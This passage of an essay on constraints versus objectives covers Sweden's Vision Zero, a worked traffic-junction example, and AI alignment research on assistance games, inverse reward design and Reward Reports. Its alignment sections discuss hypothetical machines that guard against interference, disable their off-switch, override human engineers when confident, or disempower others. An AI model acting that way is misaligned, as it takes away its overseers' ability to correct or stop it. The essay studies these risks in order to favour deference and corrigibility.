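This makes survival a constraint and leaves engineers free to optimise everything else. On a country road where cars could meet head-on, they can lower the limit to 70 km/h, or put a barrier down the middle and let people drive at 100. Sweden has fitted cable barriers to many such roads, and evaluations found that deaths on them fell by about three-quarters. Roundabouts also make crashes easier to survive, because they slow cars and turn side impacts into glancing ones.

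The policy also gave planners more responsibility. Trafikverket's *Vision Zero* describes a shift from blaming the individual road user to holding the system's designers, including road authorities and vehicle manufacturers, ultimately responsible. Drivers must still obey the rules.

One advantage of this approach is that people who disagree about the objective can support the same limit for different reasons. A lorry driver and a bereaved parent may never agree on how many hours of travel time a life is worth, but both may accept that a moment's inattention should not be fatal.

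They may still disagree about where the limit should be, because there is no single speed below which everyone survives a crash. In a 2009 study of German crashes, Erik Rosén and Ulrich Sander found that a pedestrian hit at 50 km/h was more than five times as likely to die as one hit at 30, but some died at 30 too. Somebody has to decide what risk is low enough. Sweden has also kept limits of 80 km/h on many roads without barriers, above the 70 in the table. Although parliament had settled the principle, rural councils protested when the administration reduced some of these limits from 90, which made journeys longer for people in the countryside.

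### The price inside a limit

In the junction example, limiting the average pedestrian wait to 30 seconds selects Plan B. Any weight between about 1.13 and 1.82 would also select Plan B, so the limit implies a weight in that range, even though nobody has stated one.

If the engineer can choose any timing, the implied weight is exact. It is called the shadow price, the exchange rate between aims that a constraint implies without stating it. Here it is the time that vehicle occupants lose for each second that a slightly stricter limit would save pedestrians. With p seconds of walking time, the vehicle occupants' total wait is 7.5(10 + p)² person-seconds an hour and the pedestrians' is 400(90 − p)²/180. Adding a little walking time raises the first total at a rate of 15(10 + p) and lowers the second at a rate of 400(90 − p)/90. The shadow price is the ratio of the two rates:

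λ = 3.375 × (10 + p)/(90 − p).

| Limit on average pedestrian wait | Walking time | Average vehicle wait | Shadow price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 s | 10.6 s | 3.5 s | 0.88 |
| 30 s | 16.5 s | 5.9 s | 1.22 |
| 25 s | 22.9 s | 9.0 s | 1.66 |
| 20 s | 30.0 s | 13.3 s | 2.25 |

Minimising the weighted total with w = 1.22 gives the same timing as setting the limit at 30 seconds. But councillors may find the limit easier to debate, because they can time a wait at the kerb. Two councillors can also vote for Plan B without discovering that one thinks a pedestrian's second is worth 1.2 of a driver's and the other thinks it is worth 1.8.

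A limit also makes it easy to overlook what must be given up to meet it. Reducing the limit from 30 seconds to 20 nearly doubles the shadow price, even though the change sounds modest. An engineer could give councillors both the limit and its shadow price, so that they can see the trade-off while debating the limit.

A limit and a weight also stop being equivalent when the traffic changes. If only 200 pedestrians an hour use the crossing, a weight of 1.5 leads to Plan A, because fewer people benefit from a longer walking time. A limit of 30 seconds still leads to Plan B, which now implies a weight of at least 2.25. The limit protects pedestrians however few they are, which some people will see as its purpose and others as a waste of drivers' time.

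For road deaths, the shadow price is the cost of preventing one more. If Sweden had to reach zero deaths at once, no cost would be too high. But its road budget is limited, so at any time there is some barrier it could build and doesn't, and the cost of that barrier per death prevented sets an upper limit on the value Sweden is putting on a life. The Connecticut report is right that Vision Zero rejects cost–benefit analysis as a way to set road safety policy, but Swedish officials still use it, with a value of a statistical life, to appraise individual schemes and choose which road to improve next.

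### Good enough instead of best

Herbert Simon, an economist and political scientist, described the general form of this approach in the 1950s. People rarely know all their options or have one scale on which to rank them, so they set a level that would satisfy them and take the first option that reaches it. Simon called this satisficing. For example, someone selling a house may decide on an acceptable price and take the first offer that meets it, without trying to work out the highest offer they could get.

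The method also works with several aims. A satisficer looks for an option x such that

fⱼ(x) ≤ kⱼ for every aim j,

where fⱼ(x) is the delay, cost or harm on one aim and kⱼ is the most that is acceptable. No weights are necessary, because nobody adds the aims together. Vision Zero is a mixture, since it sets a limit for one aim and lets planners optimise the others.

Simon expected people to adjust their aspiration levels as they searched, raising them when good options were easy to find and lowering them when they were not. Swedish interim targets have followed this pattern. The target for 2007 was at most 270 road deaths, but 471 people died. In 2009 parliament set a target of 220 for 2020. Sweden met it, with 204 deaths in the first year of the pandemic, and the target for 2030 is now 133. The long-term goal of zero has not changed.

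### How far deaths have fallen

The Swedish National Road Administration's *1997 Road Traffic Safety Report* counts 570 road deaths in the year parliament voted. Deaths did not fall at first, and about 590 people died in 2000. The number then fell to 203 in 2025, the lowest ever measured, according to the official statistics in Trafikanalys' *Vägtrafikskador 2025* (2026).

That is a fall of 64 per cent, but the recent figures leave out suicides (Trafikanalys, *Vägtrafikskador 2024*, 2025). Trafikverket's *Kort sammanfattning av Analysrapporten 2024* (2025) reports 21 suicides on the roads in 2024. Adding them to that year's 213 deaths gives 234, which is 59 per cent below the 1997 total.

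Road deaths in Great Britain, which passed no such law, fell by 57 per cent, from 3,599 in 1997 to 1,556 in 2025 (the 2025 figure is from Road Safety GB's *Figures confirm fall in road deaths in 2025* (2026)). Sweden's fell by almost the same percentage. Much of the improvement in both countries probably came from safer cars and better emergency care, which Sweden would have had without Vision Zero.

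More recent comparisons favour Sweden. Since 2015, road deaths have fallen by about a fifth in Sweden but by only 10 per cent in Britain. Dagens PS's *WHO* (2026) cites World Health Organization figures showing that Sweden's death rate fell by 43 per cent between 2011 and 2025, compared with 36 per cent in Europe and 21 per cent worldwide. The Brussels Times' *EU road deaths fell 3% in 2025 but stark gaps remain* (2026) reports that Sweden also had the EU's lowest rate in 2025, at 19 deaths per million people. Sweden's roads were already among the safest in the world in 1997, which makes a further fall harder to achieve.

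Norway adopted the same goal in 2001 and had the same road death rate as Sweden in 2025, according to ERR News' *European Commission* (2026). But road deaths in Norway rose from 87 to 111 that year, and accident analysts point to speeding, intoxication and inattention, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *111 døde på norske veier i fjor* (2026). The rise may be partly chance, since it covers only one year in a small country.

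Trafikverket attributes Sweden's progress to safer cars, median barriers and speed cameras, and argues that forgiving roads and lower speeds make those cars more effective. This is plausible, and the barriers are the best evidence, because they prevent a specific kind of crash and deaths from that kind have fallen. Vision Zero probably helped by giving engineers a reason to build the barriers. The policy has helped people outside cars less. In the first eight months of 2026, 128 people died on Swedish roads, 14 per cent fewer than in the same months of 2025, but deaths among unprotected road users barely fell.

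Sweden is still not on course for its 2030 target. Dagens PS reports that road deaths have fallen by a little over 3 per cent a year since 2011 and would have to fall by about 8 per cent a year to reach 133. Trafikverket therefore plans to lower the speed limit to 30 or 40 km/h on more than 1,200 kilometres of urban road.

### Helsinki's year without a death

Helsinki, with almost 690,000 people, had no road deaths from July 2024 to July 2025. *How Helsinki cut traffic deaths to zero with smart planning* (Heinz, 2025) reports that more than half the city's streets have a 30 km/h limit, which the city's traffic engineer Roni Utriainen considers one of the most important measures. The city also has fixed speed cameras, safer crossings and good public transport. Virgilio's *Zero vittime della strada* reports that a further nine months had passed without a fatal crash when Euronews filmed there.

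Some of this may be luck. If deaths happened independently at an average of four a year, the chance of none in a given twelve months would be e⁻⁴, or about 2 per cent. The chance would be higher in a city with a lower average. The long-term trend is better evidence because it depends on larger numbers. Fakti, a Bulgarian news site, reports the city's estimates of an average of 30 deaths and around 1,000 injury accidents a year in the late 1980s, and 277 injury accidents in the latest year.

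Helsinki and the Finnish government both follow Vision Zero principles, according to Antena 3's *Orașul din UE care nu a avut niciun accident rutier mortal*. But 180 people died on Finnish roads in 2025, only one fewer than the year before, according to Statistics Finland's *Statistics on road traffic accidents 2025, December*. The principles alone therefore do not explain Helsinki's success. A dense city can slow its traffic to 30 km/h without making most journeys much longer, but that is far harder to do on country roads.

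### American cities that adopted the name

Los Angeles adopted Vision Zero in 2015 and aimed to end road deaths by 2025. Fewer than 200 people died on its streets in 2015, but more than 300 died in each year from 2022 to 2024. In Washington, DC, which also signed up in 2015, deaths doubled from 26 that year to 52 in 2024. Nationally, deaths rose by only about a tenth over the same period. Overdrive's *Traffic fatalities trend down in 2025* (2026) puts the 2024 total at 39,254. The estimate for 2025 is lower, at 36,640.

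Los Angeles largely lacked this constraint. California required cities to base many speed limits on how fast most drivers already went instead of on what a pedestrian could survive, and police could not use radar to enforce limits that broke this rule. In 2018 the city therefore raised the limit on more than 100 miles of street. A 2025 audit for the city also blamed poor coordination between departments and weak political support.

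Hoboken, a small, dense city in New Jersey, did much better. By early 2024 it had gone seven years without a road death. It had lowered its speed limit and removed parking spaces beside crossings so that drivers and pedestrians could see each other. A small, slow city would have few deaths anyway, so the comparison does not prove that these changes were responsible. But it fits the evidence from Sweden and Helsinki that the goal saves lives only where officials let it determine speeds and street layouts.

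### The cost of the last death

In 1999 Rune Elvik, a road safety researcher at Norway's Institute of Transport Economics, argued that Vision Zero could cause more deaths than it prevented. Money spent on roads can't be spent on hospitals or anything else that keeps people healthy, and poorer people tend to die younger. Suppose a country suffers one extra death for every $50 million it loses in income. A barrier that costs $5 million for each death it prevents would then be well worth building. Rebuilding a quiet junction at $200 million for each death prevented would cause four deaths elsewhere for every one it prevented.

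The size of this effect is uncertain, because economists dispute how much of the link between income and health is causal, and because it depends heavily on who pays. But the logic is sound and applies even without the link to income. With $100 million, a government could prevent 20 deaths by installing barriers, at $5 million per death prevented, or half a death at the junction. Officials cannot work out which to do first from a rule that every road must be safe.

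The best reply is that Sweden is still far from the point where the objection applies. While cheap improvements remain, planners can make them in order of cost, and someone who values a life at $5 million will agree with someone who values it at $50 million on the next barrier. They will disagree about preventing the last few deaths, when the remaining measures are expensive.

Elvik's argument also applies to causes of death that the goal leaves out. *Nystart för Nollvisionen*, a Swedish government brochure, mentions heart attacks and strokes caused by traffic noise, and diseases caused by air pollution. Vision Zero covers only crashes, so a planner who followed it strictly would put preventing one crash death ahead of preventing any number of deaths from exhaust fumes.

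Other critics call the goal irrational because nobody can reach it. *What does success look like with a Vision Zero approach?* (2026), from the campaigners Vision Zero Kjipuktuk-Halifax, answers that the goal is not a promise to end all collisions, since people will always make mistakes. The Swedish philosophers Holger Rosencrantz, Karin Edvardsson and Sven Ove Hansson gave a fuller reply in 2007, arguing that a goal is rational if it guides and motivates action, and that people can benefit from working towards a goal they never fully achieve.

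This argument is convincing for zero deaths as a goal, but not as a strict constraint. If an optimiser had to reject every plan that might lead to a death, its only option would be to close the roads. Sweden avoids this by applying the constraint to road design and using the number of deaths to judge progress.

### Who gets the spare seconds

*Optimization's Neglected Normative Commitments* (Laufer, Gilbert and Nissenbaum, 2023) examines how modellers can leave a value out, treat it as a constraint when it should be an objective, or treat it as an objective when it should be a constraint.

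A constraint gives no reason to do better than the minimum. If a developer must include a certain number of rent-stabilised flats in a tower, the most profitable plan will usually contain exactly that number. Laufer and colleagues say that solutions tend to "bump up against" their constraints. If the average wait at the junction is limited to 30 seconds, it will be exactly 30 seconds.

A private company running a city's transport might maximise profit while guaranteeing some service to poor neighbourhoods, whereas a public agency might maximise access within a budget. Both consider access and money, but residents could get very different services.

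The two arrangements can give the same result at first. Suppose one engineer minimises the vehicle wait and limits the pedestrian wait to 30 seconds, while another minimises the pedestrian wait and limits the vehicle wait to 5.9 seconds. Both choose 16.5 seconds of walking time. Now suppose that new equipment cuts the time lost while the lights change from 10 seconds to 5. The first engineer gives all five spare seconds to drivers, whose average wait falls to 3.9 seconds while pedestrians still wait 30. The second gives them all to pedestrians, whose wait falls to 26.1 seconds while drivers still wait 5.9. The choice of objective therefore also determines who benefits from later improvements.

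The opposite mistake is to make a value the sole objective when it belongs among the constraints. Car companies advertise that they aim to build the safest cars, but Laufer and colleagues point out that the safest car would stay parked. Vision Zero would have the same problem if planners minimised deaths and ignored everything else. If it were only a limit on speeds, engineers, like the developer, would have no reason to make a road safer than the table requires. Sweden's falling interim targets partly solve this by giving officials a reason to keep improving roads that already meet the standard.

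### Prohibitions instead of a score

Kloumann and Tygert (2020), in *An optimizable scalar objective value cannot be objective*, go further and argue that algorithms that deal with people should not rely on a single score. People differ in their values and in what they think is fair, so there is no score they would all accept. Kloumann and Tygert would copy the legal system, which mostly prohibits particular harms and leaves people free to do anything else. They think setting boundaries may be more robust than trying to perfect an objective when people disagree or some are trying to cheat.

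They also argue that constraints often affect the outcome more than the optimisation does. For example, medical knowledge and regulations influence a doctor's practice more than the doctor's own decisions do.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's website example allows a rough test of the claim about robustness. With no minimum, diversity and well-being fell to zero, and utility fell from 18 to 14.1. If the designers require at least 4 for each, the program ends with about 5.8 each for revenue and engagement, and utility is 19.7, close to the maximum of 20. Any minimum between about 3 and 6.4 gives at least 18.8, so the designers would not need to know the right weights or set the minimum very accurately. But a minimum of 7 would reduce utility to 16.

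This supports Kloumann and Tygert, but it also shows a limitation of their approach. Designers can set a minimum only for a value they have thought of, and in Boston the wish to avoid large changes hardly came up until parents saw the timetable. Kloumann and Tygert propose reacting quickly and adding new prohibitions as problems appear. That works for a timetable that officials can withdraw, but it is a poor way to learn about a dangerous junction. The first sign of a missing rule there may be a death, so Sweden's planners were right to set their speeds in advance.

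Kloumann and Tygert admit that boundaries fail if too many people push against them. An optimiser will always use every second or kilometre per hour that a rule allows, so its boundaries need a wider margin than boundaries for people who mostly stay well inside them.

Prohibitions do not remove the need to weigh one aim against another either. Kloumann and Tygert compare good judgement to the work of a doctor, who tries to bring a patient's test results into the normal range without combining them into one health score. When the doctor cannot correct them all, the doctor has to set priorities for each patient. Blood pressure may matter more than insulin for a patient at high risk of a stroke, and less for another. Kloumann and Tygert want trusted judges to set priorities in the same way when laws conflict.

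## Leaving the objective open: machines that ask and rewards that are revised

A speed limit or a minimum walking time is still a fixed instruction, and somebody has to notice when it no longer suits the people it affects. Some AI researchers prefer to leave the objective open. One proposal is a machine that starts out uncertain about what people want and learns it from them. Another is to give the machine an ordinary objective function and a routine for changing it when people object.

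### Russell's case against fixed objectives

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, calls the usual way of building AI the "standard model". People define the objective and the machine works out how to achieve it. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, he argues that this works on a simulated chessboard but not in the real world, where people can rarely state their objectives completely and correctly. Mistakes in the objective matter more as machines become more capable. Russell expects a very capable machine with a fixed objective to gather resources and guard against interference, since both would help it succeed.

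Russell sees a milder version on social media. A program that chooses posts to maximise clicks can raise its score by learning what people like, or by changing people so that their clicks are easier to predict. He thinks this may be contributing to polarisation.

Russell's alternative rests on three principles from his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. The machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences, it starts out uncertain what they are, and its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour. AI researchers accepted in the 1980s that machines would be uncertain about the state of the world, and Russell finds it puzzling that most of them kept treating the objective as known. He would have machines treat the objective as uncertain too, assigning probabilities to what it might be and revising them as evidence comes in.

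Russell accepts that uncertainty between several objectives changes nothing if no further evidence can ever arrive, because the machine can then optimise their average. If evidence can arrive, the machine may do better by finding out more before it acts.

### What an answer is worth

Suppose the council has decided how much weight to give pedestrians' time at the junction in the worked example, but the controller does not have the figure. It treats weights of 1 and 2 as equally likely. Its average totals for Plans A, B and C are 24,333, 23,083 and 24,000 weighted person-seconds an hour, the same as the totals for a weight of 1.5, so it picks Plan B, which has the lowest total.

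Suppose the controller asks the council first. If the answer is 1, it can run Plan A and save 417 person-seconds an hour compared with Plan B. If the answer is 2, it can run Plan C and save 528. Asking this one question saves an average of 472 person-seconds, or nearly eight minutes of waiting, every hour. A controller with a fixed weight of 1.5 would have no reason to ask.

The controller can also learn from what people do. Suppose a council engineer overrides Plan B and orders Plan C. If engineers would give that order 80 per cent of the time when the weight is 2 and 10 per cent of the time when it is 1, the odds that the weight is 2 rise from 1:1 to 8:1. The average weight is then about 1.89, high enough for the controller to choose Plan C by its own calculation.

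These savings depend on measuring the totals in vehicle occupants' seconds. If the designer counts in pedestrians' seconds instead, a weight of 2 means that a vehicle occupant's second counts for half, so every total in that case is halved. Asking then saves 417 or 264, an average of 340. The unit can also change the plan. If the chance of a weight of 2 is only 20 per cent, the controller picks Plan B when it counts in vehicle occupants' seconds and Plan A when it counts in pedestrians'. Both units describe the council's possible answers equally well, and observing the junction cannot show which to use. The averages are meaningful only if the designer has a reason for comparing seconds under one weight with seconds under the other.

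### Assistance games and inverse reward design

Researchers study this kind of exchange as an assistance game. A person and a machine act in the same setting and share one reward, but only the person knows the parameters θ that define it. Together they try to maximise

E[Σₜ γᵗ⁻¹ R(sₜ, hₜ, mₜ; θ)],

where sₜ is the state of the world at step t, hₜ and mₜ are the actions of the human and the machine, R is the reward, and γ makes later rewards count for less. The person can choose actions in the light of θ. The machine can use only what it has observed, so it has to infer θ from the person's actions. The person in turn has a reason to act in ways that are easy to interpret.

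People also reveal something about their aims when they write a reward function. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats the written reward as evidence of the intended one. In its example, an engineer called Alice expects her robot to cross grass and dirt, so she rewards it for reaching a target quickly and keeping off the grass. The robot then comes to a pool of lava, which her reward does not cover. If it followed the reward literally, it might drive straight in. But Alice tested her reward only where there was no lava, and a reward that penalised lava would have produced the same behaviour there. Her reward is therefore no evidence that she doesn't mind lava. A robot that treats her view of lava as unknown, and plans cautiously where it is uncertain, drives round the pool.

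The method assumes that

P(written reward | intended reward) ∝ exp(βV),

where V is how well the behaviour produced by the written reward, in the setting the designer had in mind, would score on the intended reward. A larger β means a more reliable designer. The robot works backwards from the written reward to the probabilities of the possible intended ones. In simulated grids, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this did substantially better than taking the written reward literally.

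Inverse reward design is a good precaution against new terrain, but it might have done harm at the simulated merge, where networks raised the average speed by stopping a car on the slip road. The method assumes that designers roughly foresee what behaviour their reward will produce in familiar settings. The merge was the familiar setting, so a program using the method could have treated the reward as evidence that the designers wanted the car to stop.

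### When a machine stops deferring

An uncertain machine also has a reason to accept a veto. Suppose the controller is running Plan B and could switch to Plan C. Switching saves 528 person-seconds an hour if the weight is 2 and loses 2,361 if it is 1. If the two weights are equally likely, switching loses 917 on average. If the controller first submits the change to an engineer who knows the weight and can refuse, it saves 264 on average. Submitting plans to someone who always knows the right answer cannot make the expected result worse.

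But engineers make mistakes. If this one is wrong one time in ten, the controller does better on average by ignoring the engineer once it is more than about 97.6 per cent sure that the weight is 2. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves a related result about a robot that can disable its own off-switch. The robot never does so if the human is fully rational, but if the human's rationality is limited, it will leave the switch alone only if it is uncertain.

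A confident machine that overrides a mistaken human may be doing what its designers hoped. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) prove in *Should Robots be Obedient?* that a robot with a correct model of human preferences and errors does at least as well by acting on its best estimate of those preferences as by obeying every order. In their simulations, the robot became less obedient as it learned, until it followed only the orders that were best for the human.

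The danger arises when the list of candidate objectives omits something that matters. Suppose an engineer has seen frail people still in the road when the traffic starts, and so orders the controller to give vehicles 50 seconds and pedestrians 20, leaving 20 seconds when nobody may set off. The controller's candidate objectives count only average waits, and on those Plan B is better for vehicles and no worse for pedestrians. No weight in its list makes the order better than Plan B, so it treats the order as a mistake. However many such orders it receives, it will not learn about frail pedestrians, because none of its candidate objectives includes them.

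Milli and colleagues found that a robot is less obedient than it should be when its list of possible aims omits something people care about, and more obedient when the list includes irrelevant extras. Designers should therefore make the list too long rather than too short. They can also watch for early disobedience, because with one common way of estimating preferences, a robot should nearly always follow the first order it gets. A refusal then suggests that the list is missing something. Milli and colleagues recommend that designers err on the side of obedience while their models remain imperfect.

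More recent work aims to make machines defer to people more reliably. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) studies robots that interpret a person's actions as deliberate hints about the goal. It finds that this makes a robot more responsive to the person and less overconfident, even when its model of the person is inaccurate. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) models shutdown as part of an assistance game and treats the shutdown command as an emergency stop, whose value does not depend on the task. Engineers should likewise be able to turn off a traffic controller even if it has learned the weights correctly.

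### Building houses in Minecraft

For years researchers could solve only assistance games with about ten or twenty possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built one with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. A player builds a house in a version of the video game Minecraft, and an assistant that has never seen the plan tries to help. Each correct placement or removal of a block earns a point, and each incorrect one loses a point.

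A standard reinforcement-learning method failed at this. Most of its early guesses were wrong and lost points, so it learned to build almost nothing. AssistanceZero separates guessing from acting. A neural network predicts which block belongs in each position and what the player will do next, and AssistanceZero uses these predictions to search ahead for a useful move. The team trained it with a simulated player based partly on recordings of five people.

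| Assistant | Actions by the simulated player | Share of the house built by the assistant | Helpfulness rated by real players (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | – | – |
| Trained to imitate an expert helper | 241 | 3% | 1.7 |
| AssistanceZero | 179 | 26% | 3.1 |
| Human expert | – | – | 4.0 |

Real players also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They were impressed by how it learned from corrections. When it built the walls too high and the player broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the rest.

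This is strong evidence that a machine can help with a goal nobody has stated, but the game had only one player, who was shown the finished house as a single transparent blueprint with a correct block for every position. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives efficient methods for a human and an assistant to both learn to cooperate over repeated meetings, but it also assumes that the two share an objective.

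Laidlaw and colleagues hope to train chatbots in the same way. A second language model would play a user with a task in mind, and a third would judge whether the chatbot had completed it. This training would give the chatbot a reason to ask questions when a request was unclear. But the judge's verdict would still be a proxy, and the chatbot might learn to exploit it.

### One controller, two groups

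Now suppose the council has not settled the weight, and the drivers still insist on 1 and the residents on 2. The controller can ask both groups and get two honest answers, but those answers don't determine which plan it should run. The saving of 472 person-seconds disappears, because it was the value of finding out which weight was right. Plan B still has the lowest average, but the equal odds used to calculate it no longer represent uncertainty about the right weight. They now give each group half the say, a compromise nobody has authorised.

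Further learning can make matters worse. Suppose the controller assumes there is a single correct weight and learns from requests sent in by the public. It uses the same probabilities as before, 80 and 10 per cent, for requests for Plan C, and reverses them for Plan A. Three residents ask for Plan C and one driver asks for Plan A. Although this shows only that more residents than drivers wrote in, the odds on a weight of 2 are now 64 to 1, a probability of more than 98 per cent, which is enough for the controller to start ignoring the engineer who is wrong one time in ten.

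A better model would give each group its own weight and learn both correctly, but it would then need a rule for combining them. Russell lists finding such a rule among the open problems, along with comparing the strength of different people's preferences and deciding what to do when preferences change. He also worries that machines may have an incentive to change people's preferences to make them easier to satisfy.

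Some critics think the difficulty arises even with a single person. *The Specification Trap* (2025) argues that if a person's values are incommensurable, the true utility function that an assistance game tries to estimate does not exist. The game allows for uncertainty about which function the person has, but not for the possibility that they have none. The objection is strongest for choices like the one between a village church and cheaper journeys. It matters less for building a house from a blueprint, where an approximate objective is good enough.

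The philosopher Ruth Chang, whose idea of parity was discussed with the London airport, has proposed that machines should stop at such choices and wait for a human. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) objects that she does not specify which kind of AI she means. The kind matters because a chatbot can wait, but traffic lights have to show something in the meantime. If they keep to the existing plan, whoever benefits from it has a reason to delay the human's decision.

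### Principles that form a circle

Peter Eckersley, in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, argues that machines making high-stakes decisions about people's lives should not have an ordinary objective function at all. His argument relies on theorems about the ethics of population. One of them, from the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius, uses four principles that many people find hard to reject. The following imaginary worlds illustrate them:

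1. In the first world, 1,000 people have very good lives, with a welfare of 90 each.
2. In the second, those people have 91 each, and there are a million others with 1 each, whose lives are just worth living. Everyone in the first world has gained and the new lives are worth living, so the second world is no worse than the first.
3. In the third, the same number of people have 2 each. This removes a huge inequality and helps the million who were worst off, so the third world is at least as good as the second.
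4. In the fourth, everyone has 3. This is better than the third world, because everyone gains.

The fourth world must therefore be better than the first. But under the remaining principle, some population with very good lives is at least as good as any population, however large, whose lives are barely worth living. If the first world has that very good population, it is at least as good as the fourth, and the comparisons form a circle.

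An objective function gives each world a number, and a ranking by number cannot contain a cycle, so any such function must violate at least one of the principles. Eckersley points out that learning the function from people does not avoid this, because the people who supervise the learning hold the conflicting principles. Some philosophers give up one of the principles, but Eckersley thinks it would be irresponsible to build that choice into a machine while there is so little agreement about which one to give up.

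Eckersley would make the objective uncertain instead. One way is to leave some pairs of worlds unranked, as the minister's partial ordering of the airport sites does. At least two of the four comparisons must then be left unranked, because if only one were, the other three would settle it. Another way is to give each comparison a probability. Any complete ranking violates at least one of the four, so the chances of violating them must add up to at least 100 per cent, and at least one comparison must have a 25 per cent or greater chance of being violated. With n comparisons in the circle, that 25 per cent becomes 1/n.

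A machine with an uncertain objective could act when one option was clearly more likely to be best. Otherwise, it could ask for supervision, search for a better option or choose at random. Eckersley admits that none of these is ideal. He also conjectures, without proof, that a powerful machine whose open-ended objective is certain will almost always try to disempower others, while one with an uncertain objective will do so only if those others threaten a wide range of objectives.

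The argument is a good reason to distrust a single confident score when a decision affects who will exist in the future, but it is less useful to an engineer working on the junction. The drivers' ranking of the three plans is consistent and so is the residents', and making the controller uncertain would not reconcile them. Eckersley suspects that other conflicts between aims produce similar circles and cites recent impossibility results about fairness, but each case would need its own proof.

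### Three accounts of vagueness

Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2021), in *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, would keep the unsettled part of the objective outside the machine. They distinguish normative uncertainty, where a machine has not yet learned something it needs to behave well, from normative indeterminacy, where there is no agreed standard to learn. They think AI researchers often mistake indeterminacy for uncertainty, and they connect this with three philosophical accounts of vague words such as "heap".

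| Account | A heap of sand | The weight for pedestrians | Favoured kind of feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epistemicism | An exact number of grains makes a heap, even if nobody knows it | There is a correct weight to find | Learning preferences from behaviour |
| Ontic incomparabilism | Complete knowledge of the world would not reveal a cut-off | No weight is correct | Refusing unsuitable systems |
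| Semantic indeterminism | Each community sets its own cut-off | Drivers and residents may each be right by their own standard | Checking that outcomes are equitable |

The column on pedestrians applies the accounts to the junction, and the rest of the table summarises the paper. Dobbe and colleagues associate Russell's principles with epistemicism. This is a little unfair, because an engineer can learn people's preferences without believing, as epistemicists do, that every question about them has an exact answer. But epistemicism does describe the controller that treated four letters from the public as evidence of one correct weight.

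Dobbe and colleagues find each kind of feedback useful but incomplete. Behaviour may be hard to observe, or people may not want to be watched. Refusal can stop a bad system, but it is unclear how refusal alone leads to a better one. Measures of fairness leave open what fairness should mean in a particular place. Developers should therefore set up channels for all of these and for dissent, by which Dobbe and colleagues mean unexpected objections that challenge the specification itself. Boston's parents raised such objections when they saw the new school hours, but the School Committee had already voted.

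Gilbert's dissertation, *Modes of Deliberation in Machine Ethics* (2021), goes further and rejects the assumption that engineers have an underlying definition of value to encode. New technology changes the activities that people are trying to judge. The idea of a jaywalker, for example, appeared only after cars had changed what streets were for, and Gilbert expects self-driving cars to create new activities that nobody can fully anticipate. This is a convincing reason to keep revising an objective, but it does not rule out learning something beforehand, since pedestrians could have told the first motorists that they wanted to cross the road safely.

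### A report for a freeway exit

*Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) proposes a document for tracking such revisions. A Reward Report describes what a system optimises and why, who is affected, how they can object, and what would trigger a review. The system's operators update the report for as long as the system runs, recording each revision and the reason for it in a changelog.

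One of their examples is a hypothetical controller for the exit from State Route 24 to Telegraph Avenue, near the border between Oakland and Berkeley in California. It advises self-driving cars on lanes and acceleration so that they smooth out stop-and-go traffic. Its reward at time t is

r(t) = v* − |v* − v(t)| − α Σᵢ max(h* − hᵢ(t), 0),

where v(t) is the speed of the traffic, v* is the desired speed of 25 metres per second, and hᵢ(t) is the gap in seconds between advised car i and the vehicle in front. The controller loses reward when a gap is shorter than h*, which is one second. The weight α is 0.1.

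If the traffic moves at 20 metres per second and one advised car follows half a second behind another vehicle, the reward is 25 − 5 − 0.05, or 19.95. Halving that gap would lower the reward by only another 0.025, the same as slowing the traffic by 0.025 metres per second. The main protection against tailgating is that a collision ends the simulation, which rules out any further reward.

The report also lists oversight metrics, which officials monitor but the controller does not optimise. They include the number of vehicles leaving the area per hour, the number on each stretch of road, and the longest time any vehicle spends there. The last metric would quickly have exposed the car stranded at the simulated merge.

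The imaginary changelog runs for eight months.

| Date | Event | Response |
|---|---|---|
| October 2020 | Developers test the controller in simulation | They write the first report |
| January 2021 | A trial begins on the road | The state transport department, Caltrans, agrees to meet the two cities every six weeks |
| February 2021 | Results fall short of the simulation | Developers lengthen the simulated road from 500 to 800 metres and retrain the controller |
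| April 2021 | Caltrans reports that the controller disrupts diesel vehicles | Officials add diesel throughput and congestion to the oversight metrics |
| May 2021 | Far fewer diesel vehicles use the exit | Officials discuss the figures but change nothing |
| June 2021 | Residents complain about diesel traffic on their streets | The cities call an emergency meeting and set up a taskforce |

The February problem was an unknown condition. The simulated road was too short for realistic traffic to develop, and lengthening it fixed the problem without a change to the aim. By contrast, officials had measured the diesel problem by April, ten weeks before the emergency meeting, but did not change the reward because there had been no rise in accidents or complaints from drivers. By May there was also less diesel congestion at the exit, which could have passed for an improvement. The complaints revealed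 that the vehicles had moved to residential streets near Emeryville, a neighbouring city with no seat at the regular meetings, bringing noise and some extra pollution.

Gilbert and colleagues leave the story unfinished. The taskforce can recommend retraining the controller, and Emeryville could restrict diesel vehicles on its streets. Either step would require someone to decide how much inconvenience to drivers is acceptable for quieter streets. The report makes that choice visible and sets a deadline for recommendations, but it has no rule for settling a disagreement between drivers and residents.

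There is little evidence yet of how well Reward Reports work in practice. Gilbert and colleagues wrote one for BlenderBot 3, a chatbot from Meta, after working with its designers, but by January 2023 there were no revisions to the chatbot to record. Another reconstructs the history of MovieLens, a film-recommendation site that opened in 1997. The site once ranked films by predicted rating alone, but its operators gave popularity a weight of 10 per cent after finding that this pleased users. They did this without a Reward Report, so the example shows that revising a reward can work but not that the report helps. The freeway controller would be a more demanding test, because it also affects people who never use the exit.

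## Combining the judgements of people who disagree

Democracies usually settle disputes like the one between the freeway's drivers and residents by vote. Nobody can hold an election every time a traffic light changes, but people can vote in advance on what a machine should aim for. Each person can also build a model of their own judgement and let it vote on their behalf. A food charity in Pittsburgh helped researchers try the second method.

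### Twenty-three models and a vote

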